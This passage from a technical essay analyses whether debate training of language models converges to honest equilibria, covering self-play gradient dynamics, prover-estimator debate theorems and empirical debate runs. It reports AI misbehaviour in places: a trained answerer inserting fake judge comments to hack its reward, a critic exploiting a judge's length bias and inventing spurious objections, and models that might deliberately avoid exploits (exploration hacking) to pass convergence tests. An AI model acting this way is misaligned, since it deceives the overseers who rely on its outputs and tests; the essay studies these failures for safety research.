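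Liu and colleagues pass the gradient to Adam, a standard optimizer that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The averaging helps when training on a single loss, but it makes rotation worse. If both players in the game $xy$ follow a running average that puts a weight of 0.9 on the past, a common setting, then for small steps their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a fraction of about $19\eta^2$ per step, compared with $\eta^2$ under plain GDA. The growth is faster because each player is responding to where its opponent was several steps ago. Optimistic GDA instead extrapolates from recent gradients to anticipate the opponent's next move.

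### One model in both roles

When one model plays both debaters, there are no longer two separate players, and it isn't obvious what gradient the model should follow. Let $u(\theta,\theta')$ be Alice's expected payoff when weights $\theta$ play Alice and weights $\theta'$ play Bob. If we added up the model's payoffs in both roles, we would get $u(\theta,\theta)-u(\theta,\theta)=0$ for all weights, so there would be nothing to learn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, therefore define the objective separately for each role. The model in that role learns against a frozen copy of itself, and the update adds the two gradients:

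$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\Big[\nabla_\theta u(\theta,\bar\theta)-\nabla_\theta u(\bar\theta,\theta)\Big]_{\theta=\bar\theta=\theta_t}.$$

The frozen copy $\bar\theta$ has the same values as $\theta$, but the program doesn't differentiate through it. If each role had its own weights, this would be exactly GDA with simultaneous steps. The milder result for players who take turns updating doesn't apply.

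Sharing weights doesn't remove the rotation. A single model that plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors circles under multiplicative weights, and it also circles under this update. Suppose the model has one adjustable score, or logit, for each move, and a softmax function turns these into probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against its own copy, the slopes for the three logits are

$$r(s-p),\qquad p(r-s),\qquad s(p-r).$$

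Each slope is the move's probability times its payoff. They add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes in continuous time. Neither does

$$H=e^{-z_1}+e^{-z_2}+e^{-z_3},$$

where $z_1,z_2,z_3$ are the logits. To see why, note that a softmax probability is $e^{z_i}$ divided by a common total, so $e^{-z_i}$ times the probability is the same number for all three moves. The rate of change of $H$ is therefore proportional to the sum of the three payoffs, which is zero.

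For a fixed sum of logits, $H$ is smallest when the logits are equal, so a model that starts with unequal logits circles the even mix forever. From $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$, each move's probability swings between about 8% and 80%. With finite steps, the model spirals outwards, as in the game $xy$, because each step increases the convex function $H$.

In a debate, the two roles have different prompts and different jobs, but they still share weights. Take the checking game with a cost again, and let $\kappa$ be the cosine of the angle between the direction in weight space that makes lying more likely and the one that makes checking more likely. If the two directions have equal length, small displacements $a$ and $b$ of the two logits from equilibrium follow

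$$\frac{da}{dt}=k(\kappa a-b),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=k(a-\kappa b)$$

for some positive $k$. The eigenvalues are $\pm ik\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, so to first order the motion is still a pure rotation. With $\kappa=0.9$, the players go round at 44% of their original speed but get no closer to the equilibrium.

Whether a real network cycles depends on the game. In Savcı's board-game experiments, a single network played both sides. Under plain self-play in Animal Shogi, the exploiters' win rate fell from 52% after 250 updates to 35% after 500 and 28% after 1,000. In Connect Four, it fell only from 90% to 82%. Sharing weights between the two sides therefore allows steady progress but doesn't ensure it.

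### When the two roles cancel each other out

A careless implementation of shared-weight training can remove the learning signal completely. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this for GRPO in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, for the case where the same output is scored in both roles. Each output in their games contains a strategy for the row player and one for the column player, so it in effect plays against itself.

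Suppose output $y_k$ earns $r_k$ as the row player and $-r_k$ as the column player, and the program puts all $2G$ rewards into one group. These rewards add up to zero, so their mean is zero, and their standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^G r_k^2}.$$

If $\sigma=0$, every reward is zero and there is no gradient. Otherwise $y_k$ has an advantage of $r_k/\sigma$ in one role and $-r_k/\sigma$ in the other. Both multiply the gradient of the same log-probability, so the contribution of $y_k$ is

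$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)-\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)=0.$$

This holds exactly for every batch, not just on average. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still moves the weights, and it pulls them towards the reference policy. A developer who saw such a run settle could easily mistake that for convergence.

Nie and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to separate copies of the policy or to asymmetric normalization groups. Separate groups aren't enough without the asymmetry. If the program put the row rewards in one group and the column rewards in another, with the same outputs in both, the advantages would still cancel, because they would be $(r_k-\bar r)/\sigma'$ and $-(r_k-\bar r)/\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation within each group.

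Ordinary debate training avoids this problem because Alice's answer and Bob's critique are different texts written in response to different prompts, so raising the probability of one doesn't undo a change to the other. The problem would return if a program saved computation by entering one statement on both sides of a symmetric debate. Nie and colleagues avoid it by rewarding each output for low exploitability, which they can calculate exactly from a payoff matrix, but that remedy isn't available for debates between language models.

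### Why a lost skill comes back slowly

In the checking game, a debater whose probabilities come from a sigmoid is slow to relearn a skill it has lost. The length of the delay follows from the gradient. Suppose B checks with probability $\pi=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is a softmax over two actions whose logits differ by $z$. If checking earns $\Delta$ more than accepting, B's expected payoff is $\pi\Delta$ plus a constant, and its slope is

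$$\Delta\,\frac{d\pi}{dz}=\pi(1-\pi)\Delta.$$

At $\pi=0.5$, this is $0.25\Delta$. At $\pi=0.0001$, it is about $0.0001\Delta$, which is 2,500 times smaller. The benefit of checking is the same in both cases, but B learns about it only from debates in which it checks.

If B follows this slope from a starting logit $z_0$, it needs a time of

$$\frac{e^{-z_0}-e^{z_0}-2z_0}{\Delta}$$

to get back to $\pi=0.5$. Suppose A always lies, so that $\Delta=2$. Starting from $\pi=0.0001$, B needs about 5,000 units of time, or 50,000 steps of size 0.1. Half of these only take it from 0.0001 to 0.0002. By contrast, B can go from 0.5 to 0.75 in about 24 steps.

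Multiplicative weights would take B from 0.0001 to 0.5 in 46 steps, because it changes the logit by $\eta\Delta$ however rare the action is. A theorem about multiplicative weights may therefore describe the right game but a learner that recovers about a thousand times too fast. Bandit algorithms can compensate for sampling an action rarely by dividing each observed payoff by the action's probability, but a single check would then be weighted by 10,000, which makes the updates extremely noisy.

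Sampling adds long periods with no signal. If B writes 128 replies per step, the number of samples Liu and colleagues used, a check with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once every 78 steps. In GRPO with groups of eight, only one group in 1,250 contains a check. In the others, all of B's replies get the same reward apart from noise, so there is nothing to reinforce. If A lies in only 1% of debates, $\Delta$ falls to 0.02, and B relearns another hundred times more slowly under the plain gradient.

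A KL penalty gives B a reason to check even when A is honest, but the same factor weakens it. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a reference logit $z_{\text{ref}}$, the slope becomes

$$\pi(1-\pi)\big[\Delta+\beta(z_{\text{ref}}-z)\big].$$

Nie and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$. With that value and a reference that checks half the time, the penalty adds only 0.46 inside the brackets when $\pi=0.0001$. The penalty is better at stopping B from losing the skill than at restoring it.

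Lying returns slowly for the same reason. If A lies with probability 0.0001 and B has stopped checking, A gains 1 from each lie but needs about 100,000 steps of size 0.1 before it lies half the time. Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps. An update to a large network can change a logit much more than a step in this example does, so the ratios are more informative than the step counts, but a run could still easily end before lying returns.

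### What recent theory proves about self-play

Some of the new theory is about reducing noise in the gradient estimates. In *GAMESMITH*, Li and colleagues use a baseline that combines the average return in the current batch with a prediction from earlier ones. They prove that this baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased and, under certain assumptions about the returns and gradients, makes it less noisy than either source would alone. This makes each update more reliable but doesn't show whether training converges, or to what.

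Another team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, do prove a convergence result, for self-play in which a model learns to imitate expert responses. One player is the language model, and the other is a reward function that tries to tell the model's responses from the expert's. After $K$ rounds, the duality gap is at most of order

$$\frac{(D+B)R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K},$$

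where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D$ and $B$ measure how far the two players may have to move. The proof assumes that both players can represent their ideal solutions and that each round solves its optimization problems exactly. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The main experiments ran for three rounds, by which point the bound has fallen to only 58% of its value after the first.

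Li and colleagues say in their abstract that self-play fine-tuning will converge to its equilibrium, but their theorem covers only the average of the policies from all $K$ rounds, while the algorithm returns the last policy. They acknowledge this mismatch and say that a last-iterate result would need stronger assumptions. Their game is also easier than debate in one important respect, because the expert's responses give the model a fixed target.

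Savcı's local theorem covers the last iterate, but only for payoff tables. Neither convergence theorem covers a single network that plays both debaters and learns from sampled verdicts.

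## How close to equilibrium training must come for the honesty guarantee

No theorem guarantees that language-model debaters will reach an equilibrium, so it matters how honest they are if they stop short of one. In Section 5.5 of the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters close to optimal play will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead the judge, though they admit they have no solid argument for this. They also expect behaviour near equilibrium to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having a flaw pointed out. If the judge gave little credit for exposing flaws, debaters would lose little by lying and could lie often while remaining close to equilibrium.

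Irving and colleagues thought theorists could probably define and analyse approximately optimal play by adding randomness to the complexity-theory model of debate. Seven years later, a theorem for prover-estimator debate quantified how close to equilibrium training must come for the honesty guarantee to hold.

### How prover-estimator debate works

The new protocol exists because of obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether a large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, splits the range up to its square root into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can show with a fast test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factor. In the original recursive protocol, the opponent has to say which of the ten claims is false, so it can only guess.

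*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim, but doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.

In the prime example, the estimator can give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. A prover that claims this is too low for some interval gains 0.1 if the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. If the prover can't locate the factor, its expected gain is $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$. The estimator also has to specify how the subclaims are related. Ten independent claims with a 90% chance each would all be true 35% of the time, but here exactly one is false, so the number can't be prime.

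The full protocol runs from round $d$ down to round 0, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. It scales the rewards by powers of $r=1/\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability. The prover earns $r^{d+1}$ if the draw matches its answer.
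2. In each round $k$ from $d$ down to 1, the prover says whether the estimator's probability $\hat p_k$ for the current claim is too low ($a_k=1$), too high ($a_k=-1$) or about right ($a_k=0$). It then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, and the estimator gives a joint distribution over which of them are true. The protocol samples a set of answers from this distribution and sets $m_k=1$ if they make the claim true, and $m_k=0$ otherwise. The prover earns $r^k a_k(m_k-\hat p_k)$.
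3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's probability for it becomes $\hat p_{k-1}$.
4. In round 0, human judgement settles the remaining claim, and the prover earns $a_0(m_0-\hat p_0)$, with $m_0=1$ if the claim is true.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Until the last round, the rewards only test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other.

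### Why a correct answer earns so little

An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability $e$ of being wrong, the claim they support has at most a probability $\rho e$ of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, $\rho=4$, because overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting papers. If a conclusion needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it, so $\rho=q$.

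The theorems below come from the corrected version of the paper, dated July 2026. An earlier version defined stability through conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* about a year before the corrected version.

Stability protects an honest prover from an estimator that misjudges its claims on purpose. Suppose the prover answers correctly, always says which way the estimator is wrong, and always picks the subclaim with the largest error. Let $e_k$ be the estimator's error on the claim in round $k$. A wrong opening estimate gains the estimator $r^{d+1}e_d$. In each round from $d$ to 1, it loses $r^ke_k$ for its error on the current claim, and errors about the subclaims can win back at most $r^k\rho e_{k-1}=r^{k-1}e_{k-1}$.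 In round 0 it loses $e_0$. Nearly everything cancels when we add these up, and the estimator's total gain is at most

$$r^{d+1}e_d-r^de_d,$$

which is negative if $\rho>1$ and the opening estimate was wrong. The estimator therefore does best by being accurate, and an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

The argument works only because the rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so the estimator always loses more by being caught later than it gained earlier. The reward for answering the question correctly is therefore the smallest in the debate. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, it is $1/4096$, or about 0.00024, while the final round can bring a gain or loss of nearly 1.

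### What Theorem 6.2 guarantees

The guarantee is about a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads. An honest prover earns its reward against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has, so it can commit to its strategy first. The estimator follows because its strategy has to be tailored to a particular prover. The proof constructs that strategy by repeatedly finding ways the prover could tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth and correcting the probabilities, which only works if the prover stays fixed.

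In an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, the estimator's reply is within $\alpha$ of the best possible reply, and the prover's strategy is within $\alpha$ of the best commitment. Theorem 6.2 makes two assumptions about the questions:

- The argument is provable, meaning that some available prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that comes up.
- The argument is $\rho$-stable.

Each may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. If $\alpha<\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$ in every such equilibrium.

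The proof compares two payoffs. If the prover is wrong on a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, some estimator can hold it to $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$, where $\eta$ allows for the estimator's limited size. An estimator within $\alpha$ of its best reply holds it to at most $\alpha$ more. By switching to honesty, the prover would earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$, and at an approximate equilibrium this can't be an improvement of more than $\alpha$. Rearranging gives

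$$\gamma\;\le\;2\varepsilon+(\eta+2\alpha)\,\rho^{d+1}.$$

The theorem sets $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, so the right side is below $5\varepsilon$.

For $\rho=4$, $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem promises that the prover is right more than 95% of the time, provided that $\alpha$ is below about 0.0000024. The tolerance shrinks quickly as debates get deeper:

| $\rho$ | $d$ | Reward for a correct answer | $\alpha$ must be below (for $\varepsilon=0.01$) |
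|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 0.000625 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 0.000039 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 | 0.0000024 |
| 4 | 10 | 1/4,194,304 | 0.0000000024 |

These numbers are so small mostly because the reward is small, rather than because the proof is loose. Suppose the prover gives wrong answers to 1% of questions, and on those questions calls every later estimate about right. Against an estimator that knows the correct answers, it earns nothing on those questions instead of $1/4096$, so lying lowers its average payoff by only 0.0000024 per debate. A prover that lied on every question would still be within 0.00024 of its best payoff. Multiplying all the rewards by 4,096 wouldn't help, because the gains and losses in the final round would grow by the same factor.

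So rough convergence isn't enough for this protocol's honesty guarantee. If the prover could still gain a thousandth of the largest reward by changing its strategy, the theorem doesn't rule out that all its answers are wrong.

The other conditions are just as strict. With the same numbers, the arguments can be unprovable on at most about 2.4 questions in a million, and unstable on at most the same number. The prover could lose about 1 unit of reward on a question where the conditions fail, which would cancel its reward from thousands of correct answers. The estimator may also have to be enormous. If each claim has four subclaims, the theorem's upper limit on its size is about $7\times10^{16}$ gates per bit of the question, up to a constant factor, and each gate may call the prover. A real estimator could need far less, but this limit makes the paper's description of the estimator's effort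 as comparable to the prover's seem optimistic.

Splitting an argument more finely doesn't solve the problem. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so cutting it in half gives $\rho=2$, and a 1,000-step proof needs ten levels of halving. A correct answer then earns $1/2048$. The researchers suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave the fuzzier ones to debate.

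### Whether standard training methods suffice

*Avoiding Obfuscation* concludes that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but the passage doesn't name any such method. The proof includes an algorithm that builds the estimator by gradient descent, but nobody could run it because each step needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The algorithm shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training on debate rewards would find it.

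Some methods provably converge in simpler Stackelberg games. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) study a game for finding comparisons that models of human preferences are likely to get wrong. The leader tries to minimise the disagreement among several such models, and the follower tries to maximise it. Their algorithm updates the two policies on different timescales, and its last iterate converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. This result covers policies written out as tables, and for neural networks they developed a policy-gradient version. Their proof that the equilibrium is unique requires a regularizer, and regularizers usually move the equilibrium. In debate, where the tolerance may be a few millionths, even a weak regularizer could move it too far.

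An appendix to *Avoiding Obfuscation* advises developers to update the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against something close to a best reply. This makes sense because, if the estimator has a single best reply and is already playing it, the prover's gradient correctly predicts how its payoff will change once the estimator has adapted. Fiez and Ratliff's theorem on timescale separation supports the advice, but it applies only near an equilibrium and requires curvature that debate may lack. Several updates will be enough only if a small change in the prover requires a small change in the estimator, whereas an estimator that has lost a skill might need tens of thousands of updates.

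*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a more drastic schedule for a related game. It alternates between training a verifier and training two translators, one faithful and one sneaky, and restarts each model from its base version in every round. Restarting makes a model less likely to stay stuck with weights it learned against an old opponent, but the training has to be repeated every round. Alternation can also cycle if each new model trains only against its opponent's latest version, as in matching pennies, where the players would keep switching sides forever.

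Prover-estimator debate has an advantage over the checking game, where the reward for checking disappears once the other debater is honest. An honest prover still gains from the estimator's errors, so the estimator still has an incentive to be accurate. But the estimator gets no training against obfuscated arguments, because an honest prover never makes them. If the estimator in a real implementation could read the prover's answer before giving its opening estimate, it could also do perfectly well by agreeing, and might lose the ability to judge answers independently. The formal protocol prevents this by making the opening estimate depend only on the question, a rule that developers would do well to keep.

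The guarantee also depends on what the debaters optimise. Lechner and colleagues consider debaters that minimise their worst-case loss over both environments and opponents. In their model, the responding debater can lose every round in the worst case whatever it does, so every strategy, even a useless one, is optimal by this standard. They give an example in which debaters make many mistakes if they minimise worst-case loss, but few if they minimise regret. Theorem 6.2 avoids this problem because the estimator responds to a particular prover on a particular distribution of questions.

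### The convergence claim in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, shortly before that protocol was published. Their convergence claim requires that suitable models exist, that training has reached a local equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

Buhl and colleagues would support the existence of suitable models with a proof in which the estimator needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. Theorem 6.1, from which Theorem 6.2 follows, comes close to this for provable and stable arguments. However, Buhl and colleagues say it is unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

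They admit the most gaps in the step from a local to a global equilibrium. They think debate may be much slower to solve than the small tabular games they cite as evidence, because a model that knows something through learned heuristics may need a very large tree of arguments to prove it. They also say that training could get stuck in a local minimum, and that they have no good evidence that it won't. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, on the grounds that their system isn't extremely superhuman.

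Ruling out exploration hacking is still an open problem. One idea is to train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Another is to perturb the weights and check whether performance that seems to have converged is robust. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau hopes that learning theory will eventually produce training algorithms that come with evidence against exploration hacking, but says "we're pretty far from such results".

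The remaining claim is that training has reached a local equilibrium at all, which would be false if the debaters were circling. Checking that outputs look reasonable, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, can catch gross failures, but debate is meant for questions on which people can't reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The evidence for convergence must therefore come mostly from their other sign, diminishing returns from training.

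### What a reward plateau shows

Since the average win rate in symmetric self-play is always one half, a developer has to measure returns in some other way.

Comparing each version only with the one before can be misleading. Suppose every saved version beats its predecessor 60% of the time. That is a difference of about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a rating based only on these matches would climb by about 7,000 points over 100 versions. The versions could still be cycling, with some later ones losing to the first. A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the safety case sketch expects that measures such as Elo will always show returns from further reinforcement learning. If so, a developer won't know when play has become good enough, even if the progress is real.

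When the two roles differ, the reward can move during a cycle, but it can also stay so flat that the cycle would look like convergence on an ordinary training plot. In the checking game with a cost of 0.1, A's average payoff stays between 0.0475 and 0.0525 while its lying rate swings between 0% and 10%. A's payoff in a single debate has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so an average over 7,600 debates still has a standard error of 0.0025, as large as the average payoff's biggest departure from 0.05.

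A spurious attractor can produce an even more convincing plateau. In the game $1.5x^2+2xy+0.5y^2$, players who start at $(0,1)$ have a payoff of

$$f=e^{-2t}\left(\tfrac12-2t\right).$$

It falls from 0.5 to −0.22, then rises to within 0.0005 of zero by $t=5$ and stays there. The gradients also vanish, although the maximizer would gain by leaving this point. We should expect diminishing returns both here and at an equilibrium, so they do little to distinguish the two.

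Prover-estimator debate provides a better benchmark, because the theory predicts how much an honest prover earns. *Avoiding Obfuscation* says that a developer can therefore tell from the prover's expected payoff whether training has succeeded. This is true only if the estimator is already close to its best reply, since a dishonest prover can earn just as much against a weak estimator. The payoff also differs very little between provers of different accuracy. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, against an accurate estimator, a prover that is always right earns 0.000244 per debate and one that is right 95% of the time can earn 0.000232. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 67 million debates to bring the standard error of the average payoff down to the size of that difference.

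### Training against a frozen opponent

Buhl and colleagues also propose freezing the prover and training the estimator further against it. They suggest this as a test for exploration hacking, but it is better evidence about convergence than a plateau is, because it directly tests whether the estimator can gain by changing its strategy. If the prover's reward falls by more than sampling noise can explain, the estimator was not playing a best reply, and the size of the fall is a lower bound on what it could have gained.

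In a game that cycles, the test result depends on which debater the developer freezes and when. Suppose the developer freezes A in the checking game when it is lying in 10% of debates. B then learns to check every time, and A's payoff falls from 0.05 to 0. If A is lying in exactly 5% of debates when it is frozen, nothing B does can change A's payoff, so A passes the test even though training is still cycling. If B is checking 45% of the time at that moment, B would fail the test, because A can raise its payoff from 0.05 to 0.145 by always lying. The developer therefore needs to test both debaters at several points in the run.

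Tests of the follower are harder to interpret when the goal is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, where the follower always plays rock, a leader trained against the frozen follower would switch to paper, causing a false alarm. To check the prover's commitment properly, a developer would have to compare the prover with others after the estimator had adapted to each one, which could require a new training run for each comparison.

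A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with one starting point and training budget, found no exploit large enough to measure. The attacker may have been stuck at a local optimum or tried the winning argument too rarely. If it is a copy of the model under test, it may also avoid the exploit deliberately, which is the behaviour the test is supposed to detect. The commenter on UK AISI's post gives an extreme example, in which the models know a password that a developer could easily check but no realistic amount of exploration would find.

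Even with a perfect attacker, the gain would be hard to measure. To confirm that the estimator can't gain more than 0.0000024 when payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a developer would need about 1.7 billion debates just to make the standard error that small.

A failed attack is more informative if the developer knows what the attack can detect. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing countermeasures on models built to hack exploration deliberately. Similarly, a developer could train 20 provers to lie in known ways, hide the details from the attacker, and run the same attack on each. If the attack exposed all 20, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of flaws of that kind. The flaws that debate training produces may be harder to find, because they have already survived an opponent trained to exploit them.

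## What training runs have shown

Only a few projects have trained language models on anything close to the debate game. A run could end near an equilibrium, cycle, settle at some other point or barely learn, and a plot of the reward may not show which happened. Some work that sounds relevant isn't about this game. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correct answers both before and after it reads rival solutions, so no debater gains from another's loss.

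### Early runs with assigned sides

The first experiments used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long passages. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the design, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations, and a judge who guesses is right half the time. Radhakrishnan trained debaters on QuALITY in 2023, but his *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports no significant gain in the judge's accuracy.

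Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find a gain in judge accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. They measured the debaters' skill by their win rate against other saved versions of the model.

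In both projects, the researchers assigned the sides, and a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so training couldn't change how often the debaters lied. In the checking game, fixing A's lying rate at 50% keeps B's slope at $1-c$, so B learns to check whenever $c<1$. Real debaters could still cycle between styles of argument, and win rates against other saved versions wouldn't reveal an exploit that none of those versions uses. These runs are therefore evidence that training can make debates more useful to a judge, but not that debaters who choose their own answers will learn to choose true ones.

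### A debate run that levelled off

The most informative run so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice chooses her own answers to problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and Bob criticises her solutions. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed throughout and solves 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

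The researchers compared debate with training Alice alone against the same judge. They also trained her directly on correct answers to get a rough ceiling. Her peak validation accuracy was 72.6% when trained alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers pooled four debate runs and three runs of Alice alone, but had only one run for the ceiling. They concede that their statistics overstate confidence because the analysis treats several answers to the same question as independent.

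More importantly, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak when Bob was absent, even as her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter "for multi-player stability", and only half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions. If hacking the judge requires the weights to change by a certain amount, a slower learner will start doing it later, with or without an opponent. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the debate run and held up until the end.

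The lower learning rate would also make a cycle harder to notice. In the game $xy$, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.025 reduces the outward drift from 37% to 8% per lap, but each lap takes four times as many steps. A cycle that would be obvious at the original rate might not complete one lap before the run ends.

### Whether the plateau hides a cycle

To look for cycling, the researchers matched one debater, Alice, from each checkpoint against the other, Bob, from the same checkpoint and from checkpoints 5% of the run earlier and later. At first, later versions of each debater did better against a fixed opponent. Bob's progress became inconsistent after about 25% of the run and Alice's after about 40%, but the researchers saw no clear cycling.

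This test would catch a large cycle but could easily miss a small one. Suppose the debaters circle the equilibrium of the checking game at radius $R$, and B's saved version is behind A's by an angle $\delta$. Averaged over a lap, A earns

$$R^2\sin\delta$$

more against the old B than against the current one, because the old B is still responding to what A did earlier. If a lap takes the whole run, 5% of the run is an angle of 18 degrees. With $c=0.1$, A's lying rate swings between 0% and 10%, so $R=0.05$ and the difference is only 0.0008. Since A's payoff in a single debate has a standard deviation of about 0.22, it takes about 80,000 debates to bring the standard error down to that size. Comparing versions a quarter of a lap apart would reduce this to about 8,000.

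If instead $c=1$, A's lying rate could swing between 0% and 100%, and the difference would be 0.08, which a few hundred debates would be enough to detect. So the cross-play results are good evidence against a large, fairly fast cycle in the DeepMind run, but they don't rule out a small or slow one.

The run also had little chance of producing the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which Bob forgets how to expose lies because Alice no longer tells any. About a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at the plateau. Most of these were probably honest mistakes, since training on correct answers removed only another 2.6 percentage points of error. But they gave Bob the same reason to keep checking as lies would. In the checking game, if 25% of answers are wrong, B gains from checking as long as the cost is below 0.5. A test of the cycle would need questions that Alice can almost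 always answer correctly, and a run long enough for Bob's skill to fade.

### Where the debaters ended up

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely conceded, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He either pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem, which occasionally won him a few of the judge's eight votes. This resembles the equilibrium of the checking game with a fallible judge, in which A is honest and B always challenges because an unfair challenge sometimes succeeds. Such an equilibrium would still be honest, but anyone who relied on Bob's critiques would often be misled.

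The researchers didn't run the freezing test on either debater, so we don't know how far they were from equilibrium. They did train Bob against frozen solutions, but with rewards based on the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. So his early plateau in the main run may have had more to do with the judge than with his ability to find errors.

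In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, which exploited the judge's bias toward length. When Bob wins regardless of Alice's answer, she has little reason to be right. If Alice has no better reply, this outcome is an equilibrium of the unrestricted game. Penalizing critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words prevented Bob from winning this way. The researchers think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. They also describe a concurrent project on an easier maths dataset, in which accuracy rose even as the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

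With a weaker judge, the result could depend on how Bob behaved at the start of training. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, and prompted both debaters to mislead it. Alice learned to ignore this instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in runs with ordinary prompts. But Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors despite the training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than usual. This is what we would expect if training can settle on more than one outcome, though a longer run might have brought Bob's behaviour closer to that of the normally prompted Bob. The test was also mild, because a prompted behaviour is easier to unlearn than one trained into the weights.

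### Whether the critic needs training at all

If a fixed critic were good enough, a developer could train only the debater who answers. Training would then have a single objective, so the circling in games like $xy$ couldn't happen. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested this idea without updating any weights in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026).

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller model judged every solution-critique pair. To imitate a trained critic, they drew several critiques of each solution and kept the one that lowered its score most. To imitate a trained proposer, they kept the solution that scored best after this criticism. This let them vary how strongly each side was optimized and measure how often the chosen solution was correct.

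One experiment tested debate between a proposer and a critic on 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Selecting the critic's best attempts made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three sets, although the researchers say their samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Another round of rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

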